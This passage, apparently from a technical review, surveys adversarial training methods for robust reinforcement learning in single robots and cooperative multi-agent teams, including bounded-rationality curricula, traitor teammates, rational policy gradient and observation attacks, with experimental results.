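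Zhai and colleagues report that their method made controllers more robust to changes in the environment and allowed training against stronger adversaries. A policy they trained in simulation also outperformed a conventional PID controller on a real quadcopter. However, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* notes that their method requires more knowledge of the system than RARL does.

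That paper's own method, Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL), keeps the force limit fixed and changes how well the adversary uses its force. The adversary chooses each push with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{damage}/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is a temperature. Suppose it has two pushes and one does 1 unit more damage. At a temperature of 10, it chooses the more damaging push 52% of the time. At 1, it does so 73% of the time, and at 0.1, more than 99.99%.

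Training starts with a nearly random adversary and lowers the temperature towards zero. The algorithm draws temperatures from a probability distribution and shifts this distribution after each round, but only as far as it can while keeping the protagonist's expected reward above a threshold. If the reward falls below the threshold, the temperature stays the same or rises. On a hopping task, for example, the threshold was 5, below which the robot hardly functioned.

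The table compares QARL with other methods on 15 simulated control tasks. All figures are relative to soft actor-critic, an ordinary learning algorithm, trained without an adversary. Robustness here means reward under altered physical properties such as mass and friction.

| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Hand-made schedule for the adversary's strength | −18.0% | +11.7% |
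| Automatic schedule for the adversary's maximum force | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The third method uses the same kind of automatic schedule as QARL, so its poor result suggests that the choice of what to schedule matters. One possible reason is that a random adversary with full force exposes the protagonist to large but poorly aimed pushes from the start. But the force schedule did better in a maze where a four-legged robot had to walk through wind. QARL's robot withstood forces four times as strong as in training, and the force schedule was the only other method that ever managed this.

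Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, want to avoid both a penalty weight and the extra tuning that stability constraints require. Their adversary maximises the damage per unit of disturbance:

$$J = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \|w_t\|^2\right]},$$

where $c_t$ is the protagonist's cost and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A larger disturbance now pays only if it raises the cost by a larger percentage than it raises the squared disturbance.

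This ratio can favour very small disturbances, because most systems have some cost even when nothing disturbs them. Suppose the cost is $c_0 + kw^2$ for a disturbance of size $w$. The ratio is then $k + c_0/w^2$, which grows as $w$ shrinks. Lee and Lee add 1 to the two quantities by which they scale the gradients, to avoid dividing by zero. In this example, the adversary then effectively maximises $(c_0 + kw^2 + 1)/(w^2 + 1)$, which grows with $w$ if $k > c_0 + 1$ and shrinks if $k < c_0 + 1$. Whether the adversary favours large or small disturbances therefore depends on the scale of the costs. Lee and Lee don't claim a formal robustness guarantee.

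They tested the method on two pendulums with 20 random seeds. On a double pendulum, where a fall ends the episode with a penalty, its cost under a constant sideways force of 4 was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL, the next best method. The pendulum fell in 8% of episodes with this method and in 54% to 100% with the five main baselines. On an easier single pendulum, the method did worse than RARL both without a disturbance (1.91 against 0.59) and under the largest force (34.1 against 28.5).

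Lee and Lee also trained a controller against random pushes, a comparison missing from Pinto and colleagues' experiments. On the double pendulum, this controller had lower costs than RARL for test forces up to 2 and for eight of nine combinations of masses. RARL did better under a force of 4, and on the single pendulum it did better on all the reported measures. So training against a learned adversary isn't always better than training against random pushes, even for one agent. The comparison isn't exact, because the random pushes had a standard deviation of 3 on both pendulums, while the adversary's limits were 2.5 on the single pendulum and 5 on the double.

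### Measuring a teammate's strength

All of these methods assume that a disturbance of zero restores the original task. In a team, however, a member that does nothing is already a problem, as the beam example in the first section showed. A teammate that acts at random is no easier to work with, so QARL's curriculum, which begins with random actions, would start with a partner that drops the beam. A teammate is harmless when it follows the honest policy, so any measure of an adversary's strength has to start from that policy.

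One option is to let the teammate deviate slightly from its honest action. M3DDPG, a method from 2019 that Li and colleagues used as a baseline, does this for continuous actions. When it trains agent $i$, it shifts the action of every other agent $j$ a little in the direction that lowers agent $i$'s estimated value $Q_i$:

$$a_j' = a_j - \epsilon_j \nabla_{a_j} Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n).$$

The number $\epsilon_j$ sets the adversary's strength, and setting $\epsilon_j = 0$ gives ordinary cooperative training. A single gradient step replaces the search for the worst possible action. This takes little computation but is accurate only for small shifts in the action.

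A small budget suits a partner that is slightly weak or badly calibrated. If an honest robot grips the beam with a force of 50 newtons and the budget allows a change of 5 newtons, its partner prepares for a grip as weak as 45 newtons but not for an open gripper. A budget of 50 newtons would cover the open gripper. However, M3DDPG shifts the actions of all the other agents at once, so each robot would train as if all the others might let go together, and no robot can carry the beam alone.

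A second option is to apply the takeover model of Tessler and colleagues to one teammate and measure the adversary's strength by the takeover probability $\alpha$. The adversary can then take any action, including opening the gripper, but rarely for many steps in a row. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and the beam falls if the partner lets go for five steps in a row. Five takeovers in a row happen in fewer than 0.1% of 100-step episodes. If an attacker instead controls the partner at every step in 10% of episodes, the average number of hostile steps is the same, but the beam can fall in up to 10% of episodes, over 100 times as many.

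Training for even brief takeovers can worsen performance when there is no disturbance. On the single pendulum, Lee and Lee trained one controller with takeovers and another with blended actions, both with $\alpha = 0.1$. Without any disturbance, the takeover controller had a cost of 4.24 and the blended-action controller 8.17, compared with 0.61 for ordinary training. But on the double pendulum with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, the takeover controller had the lowest cost, 1.65, compared with 6.17 for the ratio method. These results are for a single agent, and a team that depends on each member's help could lose more.

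Li and colleagues let a takeover last for the whole episode. The probability of a takeover then determines how often a traitor appears, and a separate cap limits how many there can be. The cap fits an attacker who captures whole robots, but it is coarse, because in a team of two the smallest cap above zero gives the attacker half the team.

Whether a cap leaves the task possible also depends on what a traitor can do to the others. Suppose six robots can each lift 30 kg and the beam weighs 100 kg. If traitors only let go, four honest robots are enough, so the team can tolerate two traitors. If each traitor can also add 30 kg to the load by pulling down, the team can tolerate only one. Five honest robots can lift 150 kg, which is enough for the resulting load of 130 kg, but with two traitors the load is 160 kg and the four honest robots can lift only 120 kg.

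### Self-sabotage

When a task needs both partners, a cap can't stop the adversary from making the task impossible. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this behaviour self-sabotage, because the adversary lowers a reward that it shares. They illustrate it with a one-step game in which both players receive the number in the table.

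| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If we train the partner to minimise the reward, it plays E, and the agent gets −1 whatever it does. The gradient of the agent's reward is then zero, so the agent learns nothing. If the partner played C or D instead, the agent could learn to be ready for both.

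Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the partner to be rational in a weak sense. Its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that the agent might have played:

$$\min_{\pi_2} U(\pi_1, \pi_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_2 \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi_1') \text{ for some } \pi_1'.$$

Here $U$ is the shared reward, $\pi_1$ is the agent's actual policy, and $\mathrm{BR}(\pi_1')$ is the set of best responses to some other policy $\pi_1'$. They call this rationality-preserving policy optimisation. The partner's action C is a best response to the agent's action A, and D is a best response to B, but E is never a best response. If the agent always plays A, the worst rational partner plays D, and the agent can improve by playing B more often. Training should end with the agent playing A and B equally often, which guarantees a reward of 0.5 with every rational partner.

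The constraint can also exclude partners that are nearly rational. In another of their games, the columns for C and D contain 0.9 where the table above has 1, and E earns 1 whatever the agent does. The only rational partner now plays E. Training under the constraint therefore doesn't require the agent to do well with a partner that plays C, even though C earns 0.9 with the right reply.

A relaxed version would let the partner fall short of a best response by up to $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the partner could play C in the second game. In the first game, it could play E with probability at most $\delta/1.5$, so $\delta = 0.3$ would allow sabotage a fifth of the time. Like a takeover probability, $\delta$ would measure the adversary's strength.

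### Enforcing rationality with a manipulator

A learning algorithm can't easily check whether a neural network is a best response to some policy. Rational policy gradient, from Lauffer and colleagues, avoids the problem by adding a third agent, the manipulator, which takes the victim's place in a separate copy of the game. The adversary trains to earn a high reward with the manipulator, not directly to do damage. The manipulator learns to behave so that the adversary picks up habits that hurt the victim.

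Suppose the victim usually plays A in the one-step game. The manipulator plays B, so the adversary learns to play D, which earns 0 with the victim. The manipulator can't train the adversary to play E, because E is never worth playing, whoever the partner is.

In adversarial training, one round of the algorithm works as follows:

1. Copy the adversary and let the copy take one or more gradient steps towards a higher reward with the manipulator.
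2. Pair the updated copy with the victim and measure the victim's reward.
3. Change the manipulator in the direction that would have made this reward lower. This requires differentiating through the learning steps of the copy.
4. Let the real adversary take one step towards a higher reward with the manipulator, and let the victim take one towards a higher reward with the adversary.

The adversary also spends a small part of its training cooperating with the victim. Otherwise, it might do badly with the victim merely because it had never trained with such a partner. If cooperation takes up too much of the training, the manipulator loses its influence.

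If the look-ahead in step 1 is short, the players in the one-step game can keep oscillating. With a longer look-ahead, they settled at the equal mixture of A and B, because the manipulator could anticipate how the victim would respond to a deviation. But differentiating through learning steps gives noisy gradients, so the method needs large batches of experience.

Lauffer and colleagues tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. Two copies of a policy trained by self-play, or playing with copies of itself, earned a reward of 240 together. A plain reward-minimising partner stood in front of the plate dispenser, so nobody could serve a dish. The rational adversary revealed a real weakness: the victim had learned that the cooks move around each other clockwise, and a partner that moved counterclockwise blocked its way. The pair's reward fell to 4.6 according to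 the paper, or to zero according to the project page.

In another experiment, pairs of policies were trained to do well with copies of themselves and badly with each other, which should produce different styles of play. Policies trained without the manipulator earned 240 with their own copies and 1.25 with the other policy, again because they blocked the dispenser. Those trained with it earned 240 in both cases. This kitchen evidently allows little real variety, and the low score came from sabotage. In larger kitchens, policies trained with the manipulator also worked much better with partners from other training runs than self-play policies did.

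The most direct test of robustness used a simple coin game. Two players collect red and green coins without seeing each other's position. When they meet, the game draws one coin from each player's collection, and both earn 1 if the colours match and 0 otherwise. Lauffer and colleagues froze each victim and trained three kinds of partner against it. The first minimised the victim's reward without any constraint, and the second minimised it through a manipulator. The third used a manipulator to maximise the victim's regret, which is how much more another agent could earn with that partner than the victim did.

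| Victim's training | Plain reward-minimiser | Rational reward-minimiser | Rational regret-maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Diverse pairs, with manipulators | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training with a manipulator | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret-based training with a manipulator | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Plain adversarial training produced a useless policy, because the partner stopped collecting coins and the victim had nothing to learn from. The last two methods produced policies that kept most of their reward against both rational partners. The self-play policy scored 0.96 against the rational reward-minimiser, which failed to find its weakness. The regret-maximiser found a partner that reduced the score to 0.16, so the policy was not robust.

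The constraint as written doesn't rule out sabotage in this game. If the manipulator never collects a coin, every policy earns 0 with it, so every policy is a best response, including one that collects nothing. The algorithm still avoided this solution, probably because such a manipulator gives the adversary no gradient to follow, while the small share of training with the victim rewards it for collecting coins. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't guaranteed to converge to rational policies.

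### When the partner really is malicious

An attacker who has captured a robot doesn't want the shared reward. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the team's, playing E is rational. Lauffer and colleagues point out that their constraint makes no difference in a zero-sum game, where minimising the victim's reward is already a best response. The constraint excludes sabotage only because they judge the partner by the team's reward. That standard suits an unfamiliar partner with good intentions, such as a robot from another manufacturer, but not one that an attacker controls.

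In the table of results, every victim, including those trained with a manipulator, earned 0 against the plain reward-minimiser. No training could have changed that in the coin game, because a player can't earn anything with a partner that has no coins.

In other tasks, where an agent can defend itself against sabotage, the constraint can do harm. For example, the one-step game might have a third action, working alone, which earns 0.2 if the partner plays C or D and 0.1 if it plays E. E is still never a best response, so training under the constraint again leads to an equal mixture of A and B. That policy earns 0.5 with any rational partner but −1 with a saboteur. Plain adversarial training instead teaches the agent to work alone, which guarantees at least 0.1.

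Neither policy is right for both kinds of partner. An agent with a belief about its partner, as in the previous section, could switch between cooperating and working alone. It would need to train with honest partners to learn to cooperate and with saboteurs to learn to work alone.

Such mixed training also lets the team keep learning when a traitor is too strong to resist. In Li and colleagues' method, half of the episodes have no traitor. If a traitor can force a reward of −1 whatever the others do, the training objective is half the team's reward without a traitor, minus a constant 1/2. The team learns nothing useful from the episodes with a traitor, but it still learns its task from the rest.

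An agent may be able to limit the damage even when nobody can complete the task. Lauffer and colleagues include the game of chicken, in which the players have separate rewards. If the partner refuses to give way, the agent loses 1 by yielding and 10 by pressing on. Refusing is a best response to an agent that yields, so adversarial training has the same result with or without the constraint, and the agent learns to yield. A robot whose partner starts pulling the beam down could similarly learn to lower it to the ground before it falls, but only if lowering the beam earns more than dropping it. If every failure earns the same, as in the coin game, the robot won't learn to prefer the safer one.

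## What trained policies withstand beyond their training adversary

Limiting the adversary's strength keeps training possible, but the trained policy must also cope with attackers and conditions it did not encounter in training. Pinto and colleagues reported encouraging results for single robots with new adversaries, with altered mass and friction, and without any disturbance. No theorem implies that teams would do as well, so this can only be tested by experiment. Later experiments cast some doubt even on the single-robot results.

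### Populations of adversaries for one robot

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) argue that training against a single adversary can make a robot less robust. Their example is a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary produces wind from the north or the south. If the adversary's policy is deterministic, the robot can predict the wind in every state and learns to push back with equal force. When the wind stops, the robot still pushes and may become unstable, and wind from the opposite side would be worse.

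Training a robot against random wind helps less than one might expect, because the robot never learns that a strong wind might keep blowing from one side. Policies for continuous actions, including an adversary's policy for controlling the wind, usually draw each action from a normal distribution. If the distribution is narrow, the robot can cancel the average force, and if it is wide, the gusts largely cancel each other. For example, 100 independent gusts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 add up to a total with a standard deviation of 10, while a steady wind of strength 1 adds up to 100.

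Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train the robot against a population of adversaries. At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks one of $n$ adversaries at random and keeps it for the whole episode. The robot learns from all episodes and each adversary only from its own. The objective is

$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V(\mu,\nu_i).$$

The adversaries start from different random parameters, and no term in the objective rewards them for being different. But if the robot learns to counteract one adversary, another can do more damage by pushing in a different direction.

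If every adversary could compute an exact best response, a population would have the same effect as a single adversary, because each $\nu_i$ appears in only one term and each term would equal $\min_{\nu} V(\mu,\nu)$. The benefit of a population must therefore come from how the players learn. In the coin game, a protagonist that trains against one deterministic adversary learns to match it and earns 1. Against two adversaries, one playing heads and the other tails, no memoryless policy earns more than 1/2 on average, so the protagonist gains nothing by learning to match only one of them. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that they have no compelling theoretical explanation for why populations help.

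The experiments used three simulated robots, with ten random seeds for each setting. The adversary added its own commands to the robot's motor commands, up to a quarter of the robot's maximum. After training, the first set of tests varied the mass of the torso and the friction of the whole body. A second set gave some body parts the highest friction in the range and others the lowest. The table shows average rewards. The last column is for robots trained without an adversary but with random mass and friction, drawn from the same ranges as in the first set of tests.

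| Robot and test | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Random mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, whole-body changes | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 | 2662 |
| Hopper, mixed friction | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| Half-Cheetah, whole-body changes | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 | 3864 |
| Half-Cheetah, mixed friction | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
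| Ant, whole-body changes | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 | 6743 |
| Ant, mixed friction | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

In the whole-body tests, training against a single adversary lowered the average reward by 7.4% on Hopper and 1.2% on Half-Cheetah. With mixed friction, the same training nearly doubled Hopper's reward, so a single adversary can lower robustness but doesn't always. Training against a population of adversaries did much better on Hopper and moderately better on Half-Cheetah. On Ant, it changed the result by at most about 2% compared with one adversary.

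On Hopper, adding adversaries raised the reward in the mixed-friction tests up to a population of three, after which the reward generally declined. Every population trained on the same total amount of simulated experience, so each adversary in a population of eleven learned from only about an eleventh of the episodes. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the robot learned to exploit these poorly trained adversaries, but they didn't test this separately.

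Robots also faced adversaries from other training runs. Those trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other runs, while those trained against three were generally robust to the unfamiliar adversaries.

This is compatible with Pinto and colleagues' test with new adversaries, because a policy can lose much of its reward after a swap and still beat one that has never met an adversary. The mass and friction results do conflict, since Pinto and colleagues found a clear benefit from a single adversary on Hopper. Vinitsky and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from RARL's hand-chosen forces. This is plausible, because a push on Hopper's foot can imitate a loss of grip more directly than a change in a motor command. But the two experiments also used different learning algorithms, and neither study varied the type of adversary while keeping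 the rest the same.

### Learned defectors in a team

*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) compares several ways of training a team against a misbehaving member. In its game, six agents share a resource over 100 steps. At each step, one unit becomes available and every agent claims it or yields. A sole claimer gets the whole unit. If $m \ge 2$ agents claim it, they destroy a fraction $c$ of it and each receives $(1-c)/m$. If nobody claims it, the unit goes to the agent that has collected least so far.

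The honest agents maximise the average of what they have collected minus its standard deviation, which rewards both quantity and equality. A defector maximises only its own total. If the honest agents always yield, the defector takes everything. An honest agent that contests the claim gets $(1-c)/2$ instead of nothing and cuts the defector's share from 1 to the same amount. The honest agents must therefore infer from past claims whether anyone is defecting, and contest just often enough.

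Savcı measures free-riding by dividing the defector's share of the delivered resource by its fair share. In a team of six, a value of 1 is fair, and 6 means that a lone defector took everything. The comparison covers four kinds of training:

- A static defector that always claims.
- A single defector that learns alongside the team.
- A population of four learning defectors, one of which plays in each episode.
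- A league, in which the team trains against a frozen collection of all earlier defectors, and a new defector trained against the current team then joins the collection.

After training, Savcı froze each team and trained a new defector against it. Against teams trained by any of the three methods with learning defectors, the new defector took about 1.2 to 1.5 times its fair share of 17%, or 20% to 25% of the resource. It took about 1.8 to 2.2 times its fair share, or 30% to 37%, against teams trained with a static defector.

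This supports the idea that a learned adversary is better than a fixed one, but it is weaker evidence that populations and leagues are unnecessary in teams. Savcı compared the three learning methods at only two levels, with five seeds each. All three averaged about 1.48 at $c = 0.3$ and between 1.18 and 1.46 at $c = 0.5$. Savcı calls the methods statistically indistinguishable, but also describes training with a single learning defector as sensitive to the random seed and says that consistent results require a league. Five seeds may be too few to detect a difference in how often training fails.

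A further limitation is that these defectors seek their own gain and don't try to minimise the team's reward. The league-trained team protects itself partly by deterrence. At $c = 0.5$ and $c = 0.9$, the new defector learned to claim almost nothing for the first three quarters of the episode and then to claim on about 65% of the remaining steps, when the team had little time left to retaliate. Retaliation deters a selfish agent because each contested step destroys reward (nine tenths of a unit at $c = 0.9$), but it wouldn't deter a saboteur, which wants the team to lose reward.

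Savcı also tested the league-trained team against a defector that claims at every step, regardless of what the others do. Free-riding was 1.28, 1.72, 2.29 and 3.93 at $c = 0.3$, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At $c = 0.9$, the defector took about 65% of what was delivered. At any single step, the honest agents get no more when the defector claims than when it yields, so this script resembles an adversarial teammate more closely than the trained defector does.

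The script's success also shows that testing against newly trained adversaries can miss weaknesses. At high $c$ the trained defector collected less than the script, so its training hadn't found a best response, which would collect at least as much as any script. Pinto and colleagues, and Li, Guo and colleagues in their work on hidden traitors, report that a policy held up against a new adversary. Each result shows that one learning procedure failed to find a serious weakness, but another adversary might find one.

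This comparison did not test whether a population of adversaries would help against a teammate that minimises a shared reward. Li, Guo and colleagues trained with a single adversarial policy and still came close to the highest possible reward against new traitors, which suggests that one adversary is sometimes enough.

### Overfitting to one form of attack

Teams, like single robots, can overfit to the adversary they train with. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary*, report that this often happens when teams train against corrupted observations. Their adversary has a director, which chooses how to mislead the agents, and a generator, which alters the agents' observations so that they act accordingly. The director minimises the team's expected reward while keeping its choices as random as possible, so the team can't prepare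 for one fixed attack.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on StarCraft battles and simulated driving. They report that it withstood several kinds of observation attack and outperformed earlier methods. Their convergence proof covers the director's policy but doesn't imply that the team's training converges. Randomness that changes at every step may also fail to produce enough variety, as the gusty wind example shows. Training with a population exposes the learner to persistent attacks because the adversary stays the same for a whole episode.

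Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead attack the agents' ability to work together. They measure cooperation by mutual information, which is how much one variable reveals about another. If two robots always make the same random choice between left and right, seeing one choice reveals the other, and the mutual information is one bit, compared with zero if they choose independently.

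The attack works as follows during training:

1. At the start of an episode, split the team at random into two groups. The smaller group has between 0 and $K$ members, and $K$ is at most half the team.
2. At each step, replace some components of every agent's observation with zero, choosing those that reveal most about the other group's actions.
3. With some probability, replace the smaller group's actions with those that reveal least about the other group's actions.
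4. Raise the maximum probability of an action attack when the team's success rate passes a threshold.

In a StarCraft battle, the adversarial attack hides soldiers from their allies and makes some retreat when they should attack together. The team learns to compensate. In one task, the adversarial attack drives away an aircraft that heals injured soldiers, and the trained soldiers follow the aircraft, get healed and return to the fight.

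The attack measures coordination by the mutual information between two groups' actions. Given everything each agent has seen, the exact value is zero, because decentralised agents then choose independently. The attack relies on a learned estimate, which presumably picks up correlations that its inputs don't fully explain. This weakens the theoretical interpretation but doesn't invalidate the experiments.

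Lee and colleagues tested the trained teams on six StarCraft tasks with five seeds each. The attacks included random noise, a gradient-based change to observations, and two methods that replace actions with ones of low estimated value. One of these two, the Wolfpack attack, targets agents one after another. Interaction-breaking training gave higher average win rates across the attacks than earlier methods did. Teams trained against the gradient-based or Wolfpack attack often did well against the attack they had trained on, but their win rates dropped sharply under the interaction-breaking attack.

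Part of this advantage may come from attacking observations and actions together, since most of the competing methods trained against only one of them. Similarly, *SAJA* (2025) reports that a combined attack on states and actions did more damage than an attack on either alone and got past three existing defences, including M3DDPG. It also needed smaller changes to do the same damage. These results reproduce the single-agent finding that robustness to the training adversary may not extend to a new one.

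### From forces to other kinds of change

In single-agent tasks, Vinitsky and colleagues' results with populations of adversaries support RARL's claim that training against adversarial forces prepares a robot for changes in its physics. Their robots trained only against altered motor commands but still coped better with changed friction.

A designer who knows what will change can often do better than adversarial training by varying it directly during training, as the last column of the earlier table shows for Hopper and Ant. But this failed badly on Half-Cheetah when friction ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 of its normal value. The robot learned to do well at low friction at the expense of its average reward. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, randomizing friction and mass gave the most robust policy. Adversarial training was less sensitive to the choice of range.

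For teams, the large study by Li, Mao and colleagues compares robustness to many kinds of change. It comprises 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks in four environments:

- Robot hands that manipulate objects.
- Swarms of quadcopters.
- Traffic signals.
- Voltage control in a power grid.

The study covers MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for teams whose members differ. Each team faced 13 kinds of perturbation. Six altered observations with random noise, a gradient-based attack or a learned attack, applied to either every agent or one agent. Another six replaced actions with random, greedy or learned ones, again for either every agent or one agent. For the thirteenth, Li, Mao and colleagues drew 50 variations of physical properties such as mass and velocity and recorded the worst result.

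The experiments measured both robustness, which is the reward while the perturbation continues, and resilience, which is the reward after it stops, starting from the state it left the team in. For example, a quadcopter swarm that flies well in steady wind but can't regroup after a collision is robust but not resilient.

Robustness to one kind of perturbation didn't reliably carry over to another. Teams that were robust to disturbed actions could fail under disturbed observations or altered physics. Teams that were robust when every agent was perturbed weren't always robust when only one was. MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to disturbed observations.

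This contradicts a general reading of RARL's result, in which robustness to one disturbance implies robustness to others. It doesn't directly test the narrower claim that training against adversarial forces makes a policy robust to changes in physics. The main experiments trained teams without perturbations and varied their training settings, so they show that one kind of robustness poorly predicts another. They don't show how much training against an adversarial teammate would help a team when mass and friction change.

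The action perturbations were also mild. Under the takeover model, either every agent loses control 10% of the time or a single agent loses control 20% of the time. An affected teammate therefore still follows its own policy in at least four steps out of five, unlike a robot that an attacker controls for a whole episode.

A team that withstands every adversarial policy of one member also withstands any corruption of that member's observations. Corrupting an agent's observations affects the team only through that agent's actions, and an attacker who controlled the agent directly could produce the same actions if it knew the agent's policy and could see its observations. Withstanding an attacker with only partial control of the member can't provide this guarantee. Nor does the guarantee cover corrupted observations for the whole team.

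A 2020 attack on StarCraft teams altered a single agent's observations and did almost as much damage as an adversary that controlled the agent's actions. More recent attacks need much less information. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then altered the observations to make the predictions as wrong as possible. This made the agents disagree about, for example, which enemy was weakest.

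The attacker doesn't need access to the agents' policies, actions or rewards. Across 22 tasks, Andam and colleagues found that such attacks could be effective, sometimes after collecting observations for only 1,000 steps. Another version adds fixed changes without reading the observations. The changes point in perpendicular directions, such as $(\epsilon,\epsilon)$ for one agent and $(\epsilon,-\epsilon)$ for another, so that two robots chasing the same object head for different places. The attacks were tested mainly on teams with ordinary training, so the results show how easily observations can become a weakness, but not whether adversarial training would remove it.

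Training against disrupted cooperation carried over to tests in which Lee and colleagues disabled a randomly chosen ally, which resembles a robot breaking down. Most other methods lost much of their win rate, but the team with interaction-breaking training kept winning in most battles. The table shows its win rates with one ally disabled, and those of two variants that apply noise or a gradient-based attack to the same observation components instead of setting them to zero.

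| Change to observations during training | Eight-soldier task | Mixed team with a healing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 88.4% ± 3.3 | 88.7% ± 7.2 |
| Random noise | 78.1% ± 13.3 | 71.9% ± 22.1 |
| Gradient-based attack | 38.5% ± 7.4 | 77.6% ± 3.6 |

Hiding allies during training is a natural preparation for losing one. The other variants disturbed the same components without removing the information, and their win rates were lower, especially for the gradient-based attack on the eight-soldier task. What carries over seems to depend on how closely the training disturbance resembles the later change.

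Lee and colleagues also reduced the soldiers' initial health by 10%, 15% or 20%. Their method again won more often than the alternatives. Reducing health is closer to a change in physics, but the task is still a StarCraft battle with the same units and rules.

Unlike a single protagonist, a team can also change size. Savcı applied a policy trained with six agents to a team of 24. At $c = 0.9$, a lone defector's free-riding factor rose to 8.8, meaning it took about 37% of the resource instead of a fair 4%. A single defector barely changes a large team's averages, so the honest agents detected it late. When one-sixth of the agents defected, the free-riding factor instead fell from 2.5 to 1.5 as the team grew from six to 48. The policy had learned to respond to a proportion of defectors rather than to a single one.

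### Nominal performance

Adversarial training can raise or lower a single agent's nominal performance. It raised performance on some of Pinto and colleagues' tasks, but RARL lowered it in the later comparison with QARL. Performance can fall, as in the wind example, because a robot that has learned to lean into the wind also leans when there is none.

Several team methods reportedly lose little or no performance under normal conditions. The Bayesian method of Li, Guo and colleagues earned about as much reward as ordinary MAPPO when the team had no traitor. Zhou and colleagues report that their teams performed very well without perturbations. Lee and colleagues found that their method outperformed competing methods under normal conditions on SMACv2, a more random version of the StarCraft tasks.

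Savcı directly measures how much a team loses through unnecessary defence. A team that always contests wastes a fraction $c$ of the resource even if nobody defects, so at $c = 0.9$ it receives only 10%. The league-trained team received between 97% and 100% when there was no defector. It had learned to take turns and to contest only when someone else claimed too much.

Three of these methods include episodes without an attack. Li, Guo and colleagues leave half of their episodes free of traitors. Savcı draws zero, one or two defectors with equal probability, so a third of the episodes have none. In the method of Lee and colleagues, the smaller group can be empty, as it is in one episode out of five when $K = 4$. RARL's disturbance adversary acts in every episode, which may be one reason why RARL's protagonist sometimes loses nominal performance. Comparing the papers can't establish this, because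 the methods differ in many other ways.

Honest episodes aren't enough, however. Savcı trained agents on three other fairness objectives in the same league, with the same distribution of defectors. One objective, FEN, rewards agents for combining a high team average with a small personal deviation from it. At $c = 0.7$, FEN agents learned to contest so often that they received only 37% of the resource when nobody defected. The other two objectives preserved 90% to 99% of the resource but left the team more exposed to a committed defector than Savcı's own method did. Adversarial training can therefore lose little of the resource or most of it in the same game, depending on what the honest agents maximise.

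The other methods caused mild losses, but training against unrestricted sabotage produced useless policies in the coin-collecting game of Lauffer and colleagues.

A team may not need a training adversary to become more robust. MIR3, the method from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, trains without one. It preserved cooperative performance in StarCraft and robot-swarm tasks, and outperformed the best alternative by 14.29% on real robots.

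Ordinary training settings matter too. Li, Mao and colleagues varied 15 of them and found that in nine of the 18 tasks, they affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did. Stopping updates early, a higher learning rate for the critic, and the Leaky ReLU activation function consistently helped. Several common practices could reduce robustness, including using the same network for every agent and rescaling the critic's targets.

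Combining the better settings improved cooperation by an average of 52.6%, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%. The same settings also improved existing robust methods, by 89.4%, 65.8% and 83.0% respectively. The baseline used the same default settings for every task, so the gains would probably be smaller over a carefully tuned one.

A policy can therefore gain robustness without losing nominal performance. Li, Mao and colleagues found that policies that cooperated better were usually also more robust to mild perturbations, but this link weakened as the perturbations grew. Their results also suggest that when a robust method outperforms an ordinary one with no attack present, the baseline may simply have trained poorly, as with RARL and its imperfect optimiser. Better settings might have produced the same gain without an adversary.
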